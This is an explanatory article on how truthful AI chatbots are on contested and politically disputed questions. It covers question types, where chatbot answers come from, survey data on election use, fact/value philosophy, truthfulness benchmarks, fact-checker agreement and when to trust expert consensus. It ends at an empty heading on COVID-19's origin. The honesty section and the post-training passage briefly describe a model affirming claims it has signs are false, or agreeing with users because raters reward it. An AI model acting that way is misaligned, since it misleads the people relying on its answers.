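# Truthfulness of AI systems on contested and politically disputed questions

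## What makes a question contested, and why is it hard for an AI to answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a computer system that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a passage one word, or piece of a word, at a time. People ask chatbots about recipes and tax forms, but also about vaccines, border disputes and how to vote. Some of these questions are contested, meaning that sizeable groups publicly disagree about them. There is both research and political disagreement about what a truthful model should answer in such cases and what models actually answer.

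The definition leaves out the state of the evidence on purpose. Millions of people can dispute a question that researchers settled decades ago or one that no amount of research would settle. The two kinds of dispute look much the same to an outsider, but they call for different answers.

### Six kinds of contested question

| Kind | Example | An apt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by evidence but publicly disputed | Are human emissions warming the climate? | Yes, with the evidence; the public dispute comes in, if at all, as a fact about opinion |
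| Open among experts | How many jobs does a higher minimum wage cost? | The range of serious estimates, why they differ, and how likely each is |
| Mixed fact and value | Should the government tax carbon? | What the tax would probably do, kept apart from the priorities that would lead someone to favour or oppose it |
| Purely a matter of value | Do murderers deserve death? | The strongest moral reasons on each side |
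| Too recent to be settled | Who won a close race, an hour after the polls shut? | The count so far, the time of that count, and what is still missing |
| Status | Whose territory is Crimea? | Who controls it, who claims it, and which governments recognise which claim |

The form of answer that suits the question in one row can mislead in another. Giving two sides equal space suits the question about murderers, but it misinforms on climate warming because readers will take equal space for equal support. A one-word answer works for the climate question, but on Crimea it leaves out either that Russia has run the territory since 2014 or that most governments consider it legally Ukraine's.

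In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose 20 divisive American issues for a study of AI neutrality. They wanted policy questions driven by values, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, rather than factual questions, such as whether climate change is occurring. This distinction is useful, but value-driven questions also involve facts. How far a carbon tax cuts emissions and which households end up paying are factual matters, and two people with identical values may disagree about the tax only because they expect different effects.

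People also disagree about which kind of question they are facing. Many regard the legality of abortion as a question of value. Others hold that biology determines when a human life begins and that the law should follow, so they think calling it "a matter of values" already concedes the argument. The Russian government treats the ownership of Crimea as settled. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made, treating the question as settled by the evidence, but it stopped in May, citing ongoing investigations. In some disputes, classifying the question means taking a side. A chatbot cannot avoid classifying it, because answering with a verdict, a range or a list of arguments for each side implies what kind of question it is.

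A question's wording can also hide which kind of question it is. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University had volunteers ask ChatGPT political questions just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. One question was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" It is worded as a request for facts, and records of customs receipts and prices can answer part of it. But it belongs in three rows of the table, because economists disagree about how much of a price rise a tariff caused, the latest effects are too new for good data, and whether the country is better off depends on how one weighs a steelworker's job against a shopper's bill.

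Sometimes the person asking supplies the missing value, and then the question changes kind. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, and said that she wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor, Spencer Pratt. Claude now advised a vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Once Taylor had stated her aim, what remained was largely a question about tactics, on which advice can be mistaken in the ordinary way. (Bass and Raman both advanced to the general election, and Pratt did not.)

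### Truthful, honest, neutral, even-handed

Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes without misleading. A witness who sincerely names the wrong man is honest but not truthful. A witness who selects true facts to lead the jury to a false conclusion is dishonest, even though each statement is true. Philosophers and engineers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but the distinction is still useful in practice. A model with outdated information may mistakenly name last year's finance minister as the current one. Another model may affirm a claim because the user seems to want it to, despite internal signs that the claim is false, which is much closer to lying. A reader could not distinguish the two cases from the answers alone.

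Political neutrality means favouring no side of a political dispute, but people disagree about what this requires. Stray and colleagues offer one of several proposals, balanced approval, which defines a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible. They point out that a refusal to answer can be free of slant and still fall short of this standard, since it may satisfy neither side.

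Even-handedness concerns how a model treats people's requests. If one user wants a speech for stricter gun laws and another wants a speech against them, an even-handed model helps both equally well. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says that Claude should "treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". A model can help equally well with both speeches without holding that they are equally correct. False balance is presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

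Whether fraud decided the American presidential election of 2020 is politically disputed, but the evidence shows that it did not. Georgia recounted its ballots by hand and found the same winner, courts in several states threw out lawsuits challenging the result, and Donald Trump's own attorney general, William Barr, said the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. A chatbot might try to favour neither party by answering that people disagree and the evidence is divided, but that answer would be false. If it answers "No, Joe Biden won", it is correct, but many Republicans will hear a Democratic talking point. A gentler tone and a fair account of why people came to suspect fraud may make the answer easier to accept, but they can't entirely remove the objection, because a true answer still has to reject the claim that one side believes.

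### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

Developers rarely write a chatbot's political answers in advance. An answer takes shape in four places, which the tariff question can illustrate.

The first is the training text. A model begins by learning to predict the next word across a huge collection of web pages, books and articles, and in doing so it learns what people have written about tariffs. What it learns depends largely on how often and how consistently claims appear, and truth matters only indirectly, to the extent that writers got things right or some writers' errors conflict with the rest of the collection. A tariff that came into force after the developer gathered the text is absent from it.

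After this stage, a model can continue passages but does not reliably answer people. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to do so. Developers show the model examples of good answers and have people or other models compare several answers to the same question. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Political judgement enters through the examples, the written guidance that raters follow and the raters' own preferences. If raters mark down any answer that blames a government for higher prices, the model will learn to avoid the subject, even though nobody gave it a rule about tariffs. It will also learn to agree with the person asking if raters prefer answers that do so.

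The developer then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. For example, the developer might instruct the model to offer no opinion on candidates, or to give several views on economic policy. Because the system prompt is ordinary text, the developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, so a chatbot's answers on a political subject can change from one day to the next. System prompts also complicate research, because many researchers test models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send questions to the model. The Algorithms+Elections Project warns that these tests leave out instructions and tools that the consumer product adds.

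The last place is the conversation itself, when the chatbot may search the web and use what it has stored about the user. Search can supply information missing from old training text, but the answer then depends on which pages turn up. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the reporter of the ballot story that current tools probably favour candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media, because their positions are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed this and begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points.

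ChatGPT's memory feature condenses a user's earlier conversations and tailors later answers to them, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory switched off, a model often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location. In the Princeton test, memory shifted answers slightly towards the user's own party. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, similarly says in the same newspaper article that AI frames the candidates from the voter's own perspective. Two neighbours who ask the tariff question on the same evening may therefore get different answers without knowing it.

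All of this makes the cause of a slanted answer hard to trace. If a chatbot leaves out the effect of tariffs on prices, the cause might be a gap in the training text, a habit from post-training, an instruction, a poor search result or a guess about the user's sympathies. Readers can seldom tell which from the answer, and the prose is usually just as confident whatever the cause.

### How many people ask

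Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% (Pew Research Center) to 40% (National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center). The Princeton researchers, who cite both figures, attribute the difference to how the question is asked. Other recent surveys show that either result is easy to get from the same public.

Between 12 and 18 October, Pew asked 5,273 adults whether they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, as reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Someone who had asked a chatbot about the 2024 race, or about immigration policy in general, had good reason to answer no. In March, the polling firm Verasight had asked a broader question, with no time limit and no named election. For *Views on AI in elections* (2026), it asked 1,000 adults why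 they used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, with "never" as one of the options. About 56% chose "never", and the remaining 44% or so reported at least one political use, most often checking a claim they had met elsewhere. The question was worded as if respondents already used chatbots for politics, which may have made a few people less likely to choose "never".

The threshold for counting someone as a user of AI for news matters just as much. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports a May 2026 Gallup poll in which 7% of adults relied on AI for news "a great deal" or "a fair amount", while 57% did not use it for news at all. The share of users is therefore 7% or about 43%, depending on whether lighter use counts. The same choice arises in an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes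 and another 16% did so rarely.

The percentage also depends on who is counted. Pew's 8% of all adults is 15% of chatbot users, as the local news site FingerLakes1.com noted in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Change Research's May poll of 1,892 registered voters for *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) also found 15%, but that is the share who thought they were likely to consult a chatbot about candidates, so it measures intention rather than use. Pew's 8% looks like the soundest estimate for deliberate research on one midterm election, while something near 40% is believable for any political use.

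Even the low figure comes to more than 20 million people, and their requests bear directly on truthfulness. Of the 427 election users in Pew's October sample, 71% had asked a chatbot to check the accuracy of something they had heard or read, and 40% had asked for suggestions on how to choose a candidate (the margin of error for this group is 5.7 points either way). Election use is more common among adults under 50, at 11%, than among older adults, at 4%. It could still grow. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently. According to the write-up of the Change Research poll, 4% of American voters looked for political information online in 1996, and 29% did eight years later.

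These election figures leave out the AI text that people see without seeking it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times the share who expected to use a chatbot. It is unclear how many political searches bring up an AI summary, but when one does, a voter who asked a search engine reads an AI's answer.

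## How can anyone say what the true answer is when facts and values are mixed?

Marking an answer right or wrong requires a ground truth, meaning an answer already accepted as correct. Anyone can look up the boiling point of water at sea level. "Does raising the minimum wage hurt workers?" is harder to mark, partly because economists disagree about how many jobs are at stake. Whoever writes the answer key must also decide what counts as hurting workers and how strong the evidence must be to justify a "yes". Philosophers were debating both kinds of decision long before chatbots existed.

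### Words with no agreed meaning

Two people can agree on every fact about Singapore and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. They can agree, for example, that it holds regular elections that opposition parties contest, and that the People's Action Party has won every general election since 1959.

Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that such disputes can go on forever without anyone being confused. People use an essentially contested concept to praise an achievement that has several parts, and they can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves. What counts as success also changes with circumstances that nobody can foresee, and each user of the concept knows that others apply it by different criteria. Democracy was one of his main examples. For some people it means above all that a majority can choose and remove the government. Others put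 first every citizen's equal chance of reaching office, or citizens' continuous participation in politics at all levels. In the Singapore case, someone who holds the first view will ask whether voters could in practice remove the ruling party, while someone who holds the last will look at the laws on protest.

Gallie himself raised the objection that people may be using one word for several different things, and that the quarrel would stop if each thing had its own name. He answered that the rival users all claim to be carrying on the same original example. He imagined bowling teams that all model themselves on one admired past team, one by copying its speed and another its aim, each sure that it plays the game the right way. For democracy, the original example is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. If the parties to a dispute share no such example, the objection succeeds,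 and a chatbot should separate the meanings.

Some answers are still false however one ranks the parts of democracy, such as "Singapore has never held an election." Gallie also thought that people who rank the parts differently can still argue productively, because good evidence can rightly persuade someone who is wavering, and firm opponents who are not persuaded still recognise that they have to answer it. So an answer key for the Singapore question can list the facts that a good answer must get right and state which of them matter to which idea of democracy, but it cannot be just a yes or no.

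### Words that describe and judge at once

One approach would be to rewrite each question in neutral vocabulary, settle the facts and leave the judgement to the reader, but *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (Putnam, 2004) argues that this does not work for some words.

Putnam's main example was "cruel". Someone who calls a child's teacher very cruel is criticising him, but a historian can use the same word to report that a regime was so cruel that it provoked rebellions. Philosophers who wanted to separate fact and value proposed splitting the word into a description, such as "causes deep suffering", and an attitude of disapproval. Putnam replied that nobody can state the descriptive half without using "cruel" or a synonym. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent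 may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. A speaker can apply the word well to new cases only if they can adopt, at least in imagination, the point of view from which cruelty is bad.

Richard Hare, one of the philosophers Putnam was answering, argued that people can use words like "rude" without making a value judgment. In his example, a schoolboy hits a classmate who spat in his face, the teacher calls this rude, and the boy later agrees with a grin that it was. Putnam replied that the boy may well think rudeness is wrong but sometimes deserved. It would be worth remarking that rudeness can be deserved only because the word "rude" already carries criticism.

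Political vocabulary is full of such words, including "torture", "exploitation" and "terrorist". If someone asks a chatbot whether solitary confinement is cruel, it can report how long prisoners spend alone and how isolation affects their health. Those facts are relevant, but deciding whether the practice is cruel also requires a value judgement. Putnam's argument shows that many words mix description with evaluation, but plenty of questions still have factual answers. For example, once someone has defined "solitary confinement", we can count how many prisoners were in it last Tuesday.

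### How much evidence is enough

Values come in even where the wording is neutral. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want far more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

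Suppose that, compared with not acting, acting on a claim brings a gain G if the claim is true and a loss L if it is false. If the claim has probability p of being true, acting is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L / (G + L). This threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal, and 99% when the loss is 99 times the gain.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this reasoning against Rudner. Someone might be confident enough that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus to inject pet monkeys with it, but not children. The harm from an error depends on the use, which the hypothesis doesn't specify, so there is no single threshold of confidence for accepting it. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. The point applies well to chatbots, because the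 same answer about the minimum wage may reach a senator's aide drafting a bill or a student writing an essay, and the model seldom has information about which.

Rudner anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 90% is accepting another hypothesis, that 90% is the right figure, and this can be mistaken too. Douglas agrees in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, and adds that value judgements enter before anyone calculates a probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Later groups of experts looked at the same slides and reached different cancer rates. In one of these reviews, seven pathologists settled their differences by majority vote. A pathologist who tends to call doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer and weak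 regulation more likely, while the opposite habit makes needless regulation more likely. Both are ways of handling honest uncertainty, and the pathologist's choice is already in the data when a statistician receives them.

Rudner and Douglas are right that giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers does not get rid of value judgements, but it usually makes them matter less. Few users will act differently if a chatbot answers "70%" where the evidence supports 65%, whereas answering "yes" where the truth is "no" does more damage.

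None of this makes the truth depend on what people want. Douglas writes that "Values cannot act in place of evidence"; they can only help set how much evidence a claim needs. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse, but this policy doesn't change who is having one. A criminal court likewise lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

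That reply seems to me correct as far as it goes, though the wording needs care: a threshold can be abused.

Someone who dislikes a conclusion can avoid accepting it, without denying the evidence for it, by repeatedly asking for more. No formula determines how much evidence is too much to ask for, but we can check whether a person or chatbot is consistent by seeing if they require as much for a claim with equal stakes that suits the other side.

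### What benchmarks count as true

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the first well-known truthfulness test for language models, consists mostly of questions where these difficulties are small. Its 817 questions are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A claim counts as true if it describes the literal truth about the real world, and as false if it holds only within a belief system or tradition. The claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years' bad luck is therefore false. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human. Any answer that asserted nothing false counted as truthful, including "I have no comment", and the team scored informativeness separately. This rule matters a good deal for political questions, because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing to answer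 all of them.

In the same year, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed in *Truthful AI* that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Applying this standard requires a threshold like Rudner's, because somebody has to decide how much risk of error is acceptable. Evans and colleagues also proposed institutions to make such judgements, and warned that political interests might capture these institutions.

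Many later factual benchmarks leave out disputed questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) and Google's revision of it, SimpleQA Verified (2025), use short questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. Tests of political answers can't leave out disputed questions, and they tend to use people's judgement instead of an answer key. Stray and colleagues use the judgement of the opposing sides of each dispute. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, use experts from fields such as intelligence analysis, journalism and law to assess how AI systems report the news.

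Their experts first sort each prompt by kind, because what counts as neutral depends on the kind. A model told to argue one side is neutral if it does so faithfully. A "should" question calls for a balanced presentation, and a false premise calls for correction. Two experts then label each answer independently, and a senior expert settles any disagreements. On about 160 answers, the two reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce). Alpha was 0.65 for which way the non-neutral answers leaned, just under the team's minimum of 0.67, and 0.83 for the simpler job of classifying the sources an answer cited.

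These figures show that two qualified people can apply the same flowchart in much the same way, but not that the flowchart is right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another panel might have set other targets. One of their rules also penalizes an answer for treating strongly and weakly supported claims as equals, so someone must already know which claims have strong support.

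### How far fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers do this work daily, and academics have disagreed about whether it can succeed. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and that they rate predictions about events that have not happened. They criticized fact-checkers' methods but did not measure how often fact-checkers agree. Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that the major American fact-checkers are largely consistent when they examine the same claims.

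Later studies partly support both camps. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two outlets seldom rated the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on middle ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false". *"Fact-Checking" Fact Checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The verdicts matched on 521 (70%). After the researchers accounted for differences in the rating scales and in what each outlet had examined, only one real contradiction remained.

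An invented example shows why the middle of the rating scale is difficult. A mayor says, "Burglaries fell 30% because of my police reforms." The fall is real, but burglaries also fell 25% in neighbouring cities that had not reformed their police. One fact-checker gives most weight to the correct number and rates the statement mostly true. Another thinks the main claim is that the reforms caused the fall, and rates the statement mostly false. They agree on every fact but differ over how much each part counts, and readers can't see this from a single verdict. The problem hardly arises with a plain falsehood, because every weighting gives the same result.

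### The minimum wage question, taken apart

If a single verdict hides how its parts were weighted, each part should be assessed separately. Answering "Does raising the minimum wage hurt workers?" first requires defining "workers" and "hurt". "Workers" might mean people who now earn less than the new minimum, all employees, or job-seekers as well. "Hurt" might refer to hourly pay, yearly income or the loss of a job. Suppose the question is whether increases of the size that states have usually made reduce the yearly earnings of low-paid workers in the United States.

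The main empirical question is then how many jobs disappear as pay rises. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, 2019) studied 138 state increases between 1979 and 2016. In the five years after an increase, the jobs lost below the new minimum roughly equalled those gained at or just above it. Those minimums ranged from 37% to 59% of the median wage, so the result is a poor guide to much higher ones. *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2022) surveyed the American research and found that nearly 80% of estimates pointed towards job losses. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) put the results of 72 published studies on a common scale and found a median of −0.13, meaning that a 10% rise in a group's pay goes with a 1.3% fall in its employment. The two surveys are compatible, since most estimates can be negative and still small.

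Economists still disagree about how recent, larger minimum wage increases affect employment. After California set a $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers in April 2024, Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) found that employment in the industry fell 2.7% relative to the rest of the country, or 3.2% after adjusting for earlier trends. Their median estimate was a loss of about 18,000 jobs. Reich and Sosinskiy, at the University of California, Berkeley, found no job losses.

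The remaining question, how to weigh a lost job against many modest raises, is about values. In a simplified example, 1,000 workers each earn $20,000 a year and their pay rises 10%. Those who lose their jobs earn nothing for the year, and the example leaves out prices, hours and employers' profits.

| Fall in employment | Jobs lost | Change in the group's total pay | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
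| 1.3% (the median estimate) | 13 | +8.6% | 7.6 |
| 5% | 50 | +4.5% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 100 | −1.0% | 0.9 |

The break-even weight is the total gains divided by the total losses. The losses outweigh the gains if a dollar lost by someone who loses a job counts more than that many times as much as a dollar gained by someone who keeps one. In the first row, 987 workers gain $2,000 each and 13 lose $20,000 each, so the break-even weight is 7.6. At this median estimate, a person has to give the job-losers very heavy priority to conclude that the increase harms the group overall. If employment falls by 5%, a weight of two is enough, and many people would think that reasonable.

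An answer built from these parts might read:

> Raising the minimum wage usually doesn't hurt low-wage workers as a group, though some can lose out. Past state increases in the US have raised low-wage workers' pay, and most studies find small job losses or none. The effects of much larger increases are less certain, and economists disagree about California's $20 fast-food minimum. Whether an increase is worth it depends partly on how you weigh a few people losing their jobs against many earning more. The size of the increase and local wages also matter.

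A marker can check most of this, because the sentences about pay and jobs are right or wrong given the research. The marker would fail an answer that ruled out job losses anywhere or predicted mass unemployment from every increase. The answer key can also require a mention of the trade-off without specifying how to weigh it.

### Who chooses the parts

The choice of those parts can still favour one side. The example covered only the earnings of low-paid workers. Opponents of an increase would also want to include customers who pay higher prices and owners of small firms, while supporters might add lower staff turnover or workers' stronger bargaining position. Asking people on both sides what is missing is a good way to find such gaps. Their views should not decide the findings themselves, because the number of jobs lost in California does not depend on which side approves of the figure.

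The question's wording deserves the same suspicion. "Hurt" encourages an answer that starts with job losses, and "help" one that starts with raises. One test is to ask the question both ways and compare the answers. The opening words will differ, since "usually not" to one question corresponds to "usually yes" to the other, but the estimates, the doubts and the trade-off should stay the same. If the model reports smaller job losses when asked about "help", the wording has changed its account of the facts.

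Splitting a question into parts also works better for some words than for others. In the wage question, lost income covers much of what people mean by "hurt", so answering the parts comes close to answering the whole question. Splitting works less well for "Is the death penalty cruel?", for Putnam's reasons. An answer can describe how executions go wrong, how long prisoners wait and what the law permits, and a marker can check each of these. Whether the death penalty is "cruel" still requires a judgement that those checks don't provide, so an answer key should leave that part unmarked.

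## When should a model rely on expert consensus, and when should it give odds?

A good answer about the minimum wage relies on facts from economists, which a chatbot can't check against employers' payrolls. Most factual answers depend on other people's work in this way. A model can usually state the relevant experts' conclusion when they agree for good reasons. If they are split, or agree for bad reasons, it is more truthful to give the likelihood of each possibility.

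### Why agreement among experts counts

Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, compares scientists to plumbers in *Why Should We Trust Science?*. We trust plumbers because they have trained for the job and generally do it well. Scientists have trained to study the world, and their record includes medicines and successful predictions. Individual scientists can still be incompetent or corrupt, so Oreskes also stresses the ways they check one another. Referees criticise a paper before a journal publishes it, and other researchers find weaknesses when they try to build on it. These checks make it harder for one person's bias to decide the conclusion.

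In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to trust many judges over one. His theorem, the simplest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns a majority vote between two answers. If each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any one voter. Suppose 11 experts are each right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly k are right is C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k experts out of 11. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives the majority a 92% chance of being right. If ten of the experts copy the eleventh, that chance falls to 70%. If the experts are independent but each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, less often than any one expert.

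Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out how much a second opinion should move a listener. When an expert, X, believes a claim, the weight of that belief is the chance that X would hold it if the claim were true, divided by the chance that X would hold it if the claim were false. For an expert who is right 70% of the time, this ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which raises an undecided listener's confidence from 50% to 70%. If a second expert, Y, agrees and is equally good and independent, the listener multiplies the odds by 2.3 again and reaches 84%. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y would agree with X whether or not the claim was true. The second ratio is then 1, and the listener stays at 70%.

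Y can add evidence without starting from scratch. A scientist who checks X's argument and would probably have found any serious flaw gives the listener new evidence by agreeing with it. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that opinions without this independence can sometimes count too. For example, a disciple who compared many gurus before choosing one provides some evidence that this guru is worth hearing. But a thousand disciples who joined because the others had joined provide hardly any more.

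Goldman thinks a layperson can use five kinds of evidence to choose between rival experts: the number of experts on each side, the experts' arguments, their credentials, signs of bias, and their track records. Bias can have a large effect. In a comparison he cites of studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Track records may be the best evidence, because someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

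Goldman was writing about people who cannot judge the technical arguments for themselves, and this no longer describes AI models in every field. The forecaster Robert de Neufville notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they can now solve important open problems in mathematics, where a valid proof is correct however many people doubt it. But in medicine and history, a model has only the observations that people happened to make and publish. If its own reading of them conflicts with a strong consensus, it should report the consensus first and then offer its doubts as doubts. It should also be cautious because a popular chatbot can give the same wrong answer to millions of people, while a doctor with an eccentric theory misleads a few hundred patients. The agreement of those millions would then be no stronger evidence than a single opinion.

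### When agreement reflects knowledge

Real experts are never fully independent, since they read the same journals and use the same instruments. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore replaced Condorcet's independence assumption with a weaker one and proved a more modest theorem, in which large crounds are fallible but still better than small groups. For example, suppose the available evidence is sound on nine questions out of ten, and each expert gets these right 75% of the time. On the tenth, the evidence is misleading, and each expert is right only 25% of the time. The average expert is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of 11 is right 87% of the time, compared with 92% if the experts were independent. Adding experts can never raise this above 90%, because the misleading evidence makes most of them wrong on the same question.

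An outsider needs some way to recognise when expert consensus is unreliable. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that agreement supports a claim when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Experts may instead agree by luck, through a common bias, or because they want to present a united front. For example, in 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

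According to Miller, knowledge is the most likely explanation of a consensus when three conditions hold. First, the experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their key terms, which he calls social calibration. The governments that agreed on a population document in Cairo in 1994 arguably failed this test, because each could read phrases like "reproductive rights" in its own way. Second, different kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and nobody ignores or suppresses contrary findings. Third, the experts are socially diverse, so no shared interest or background accounts for their agreement. Miller illustrates this condition with an imaginary case in which many kinds of study find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have supported all of them.

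A consensus can meet these conditions to varying degrees. If it meets them poorly, the experts' agreement gives no extra reason to believe the claim, though the claim may still be true and the evidence for it may still be good.

### Continental drift, ulcers and airborne COVID-19

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single land mass and then drifted apart. Most geologists rejected this until the 1960s, especially in the United States. Wegener pointed to coastlines that fitted together, matching fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot. His critics objected, with good reason, that the forces he proposed were far too weak to move a continent. But they explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk, even though gravity measurements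 suggested that continental rock was too light to sink.

A model following Miller's conditions would have called the question open, because the lines of evidence conflicted and opinion varied by region. Drift had more support among geologists in South Africa, where some of the matching rocks are. Calling the question open was better than dismissing Wegener, as many American geologists did, but the model would have had no good reason to declare him right until surveys showed that the ocean floor was spreading.

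The ulcer case is harder. Miller describes about thirty years, from the mid-1950s, in which doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the usual cause was a bacterium. A 1954 paper by Palmer, a prominent scientist, seemed to refute the bacterial theory, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to look further, since patients took antacids for years but would need antibiotics only once. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to make his case, and he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

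In 1970, though, Miller's conditions would have given little reason to doubt the consensus on ulcers. Reducing acid did help ulcers heal, even if they often came back, and reports of stomach bacteria were scattered. The philosopher Paul Thagard holds that doctors resisted the bacterial theory until the mid-1980s because it did not yet explain the evidence coherently. Miller thinks this leaves out money and status. If Thagard is mostly right, a model that repeated the consensus in 1970 would have made a reasonable mistake. Later, it could have done better than official advice. A controlled trial found in 1988 that ulcers returned far less often in patients whose bacteria had been eradicated, but an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics until 1994.

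With COVID-19, the problem was an official body's advice more than a scientific consensus. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization announced on social media that the disease was "NOT airborne". Earlier that month, 61 people, one of whom already had symptoms, had attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State, and 52 of the others became confirmed or probable cases. American health officials published these details in May. In July, 239 scientists backed an appeal to recognise airborne spread. Over the following year, the WHO conceded that the virus could spread through the air in crowded and badly ventilated rooms, but it did not plainly call it airborne until December 2021.

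Miller's conditions would have helped most here. Specialists in hospital infection tended to reserve "airborne" for diseases such as measles, whose particles drift a long way, whereas physicists applied it to anything that people breathe in from the air. Large droplets mostly fall within a metre or two, so they could not easily explain the choir outbreak, and experts on airborne particles had little influence on the early advice. By the summer of 2020, a model could have said that the virus probably spread through shared indoor air and that opening windows was worthwhile.

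### How often the consensus is wrong

These cases are famous because the experts were wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. Oreskes devotes a chapter of her book to failures, and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia lists continental drift among them, alongside eugenics and the advice on dental floss. Outsiders who attacked a consensus and turned out to be mistaken are far more common, but few people would read a chapter about them. For example, a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS. South Africa's government took them seriously around 2000 and delayed giving patients antiretroviral drugs. Harvard researchers later estimated that this led to more than 330,000 deaths.

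Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The profits from antacids look suspicious now that we know bacteria cause ulcers, but somebody profits from nearly every medical treatment, including the ones that work.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 well-established claims are wrong, and that a model uses Miller's conditions to flag doubtful ones. If it flags 80% of the wrong claims (16) and 10% of the sound ones (98), the consensus is right in 86% of the flagged cases. A flag is therefore a reason to be less confident and to look at the evidence directly, but seldom a reason to side with the dissenters. Only four of the 886 unflagged claims are wrong, so a plain statement serves readers better than a percentage for claims in this group.

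### The origin of COVID-19

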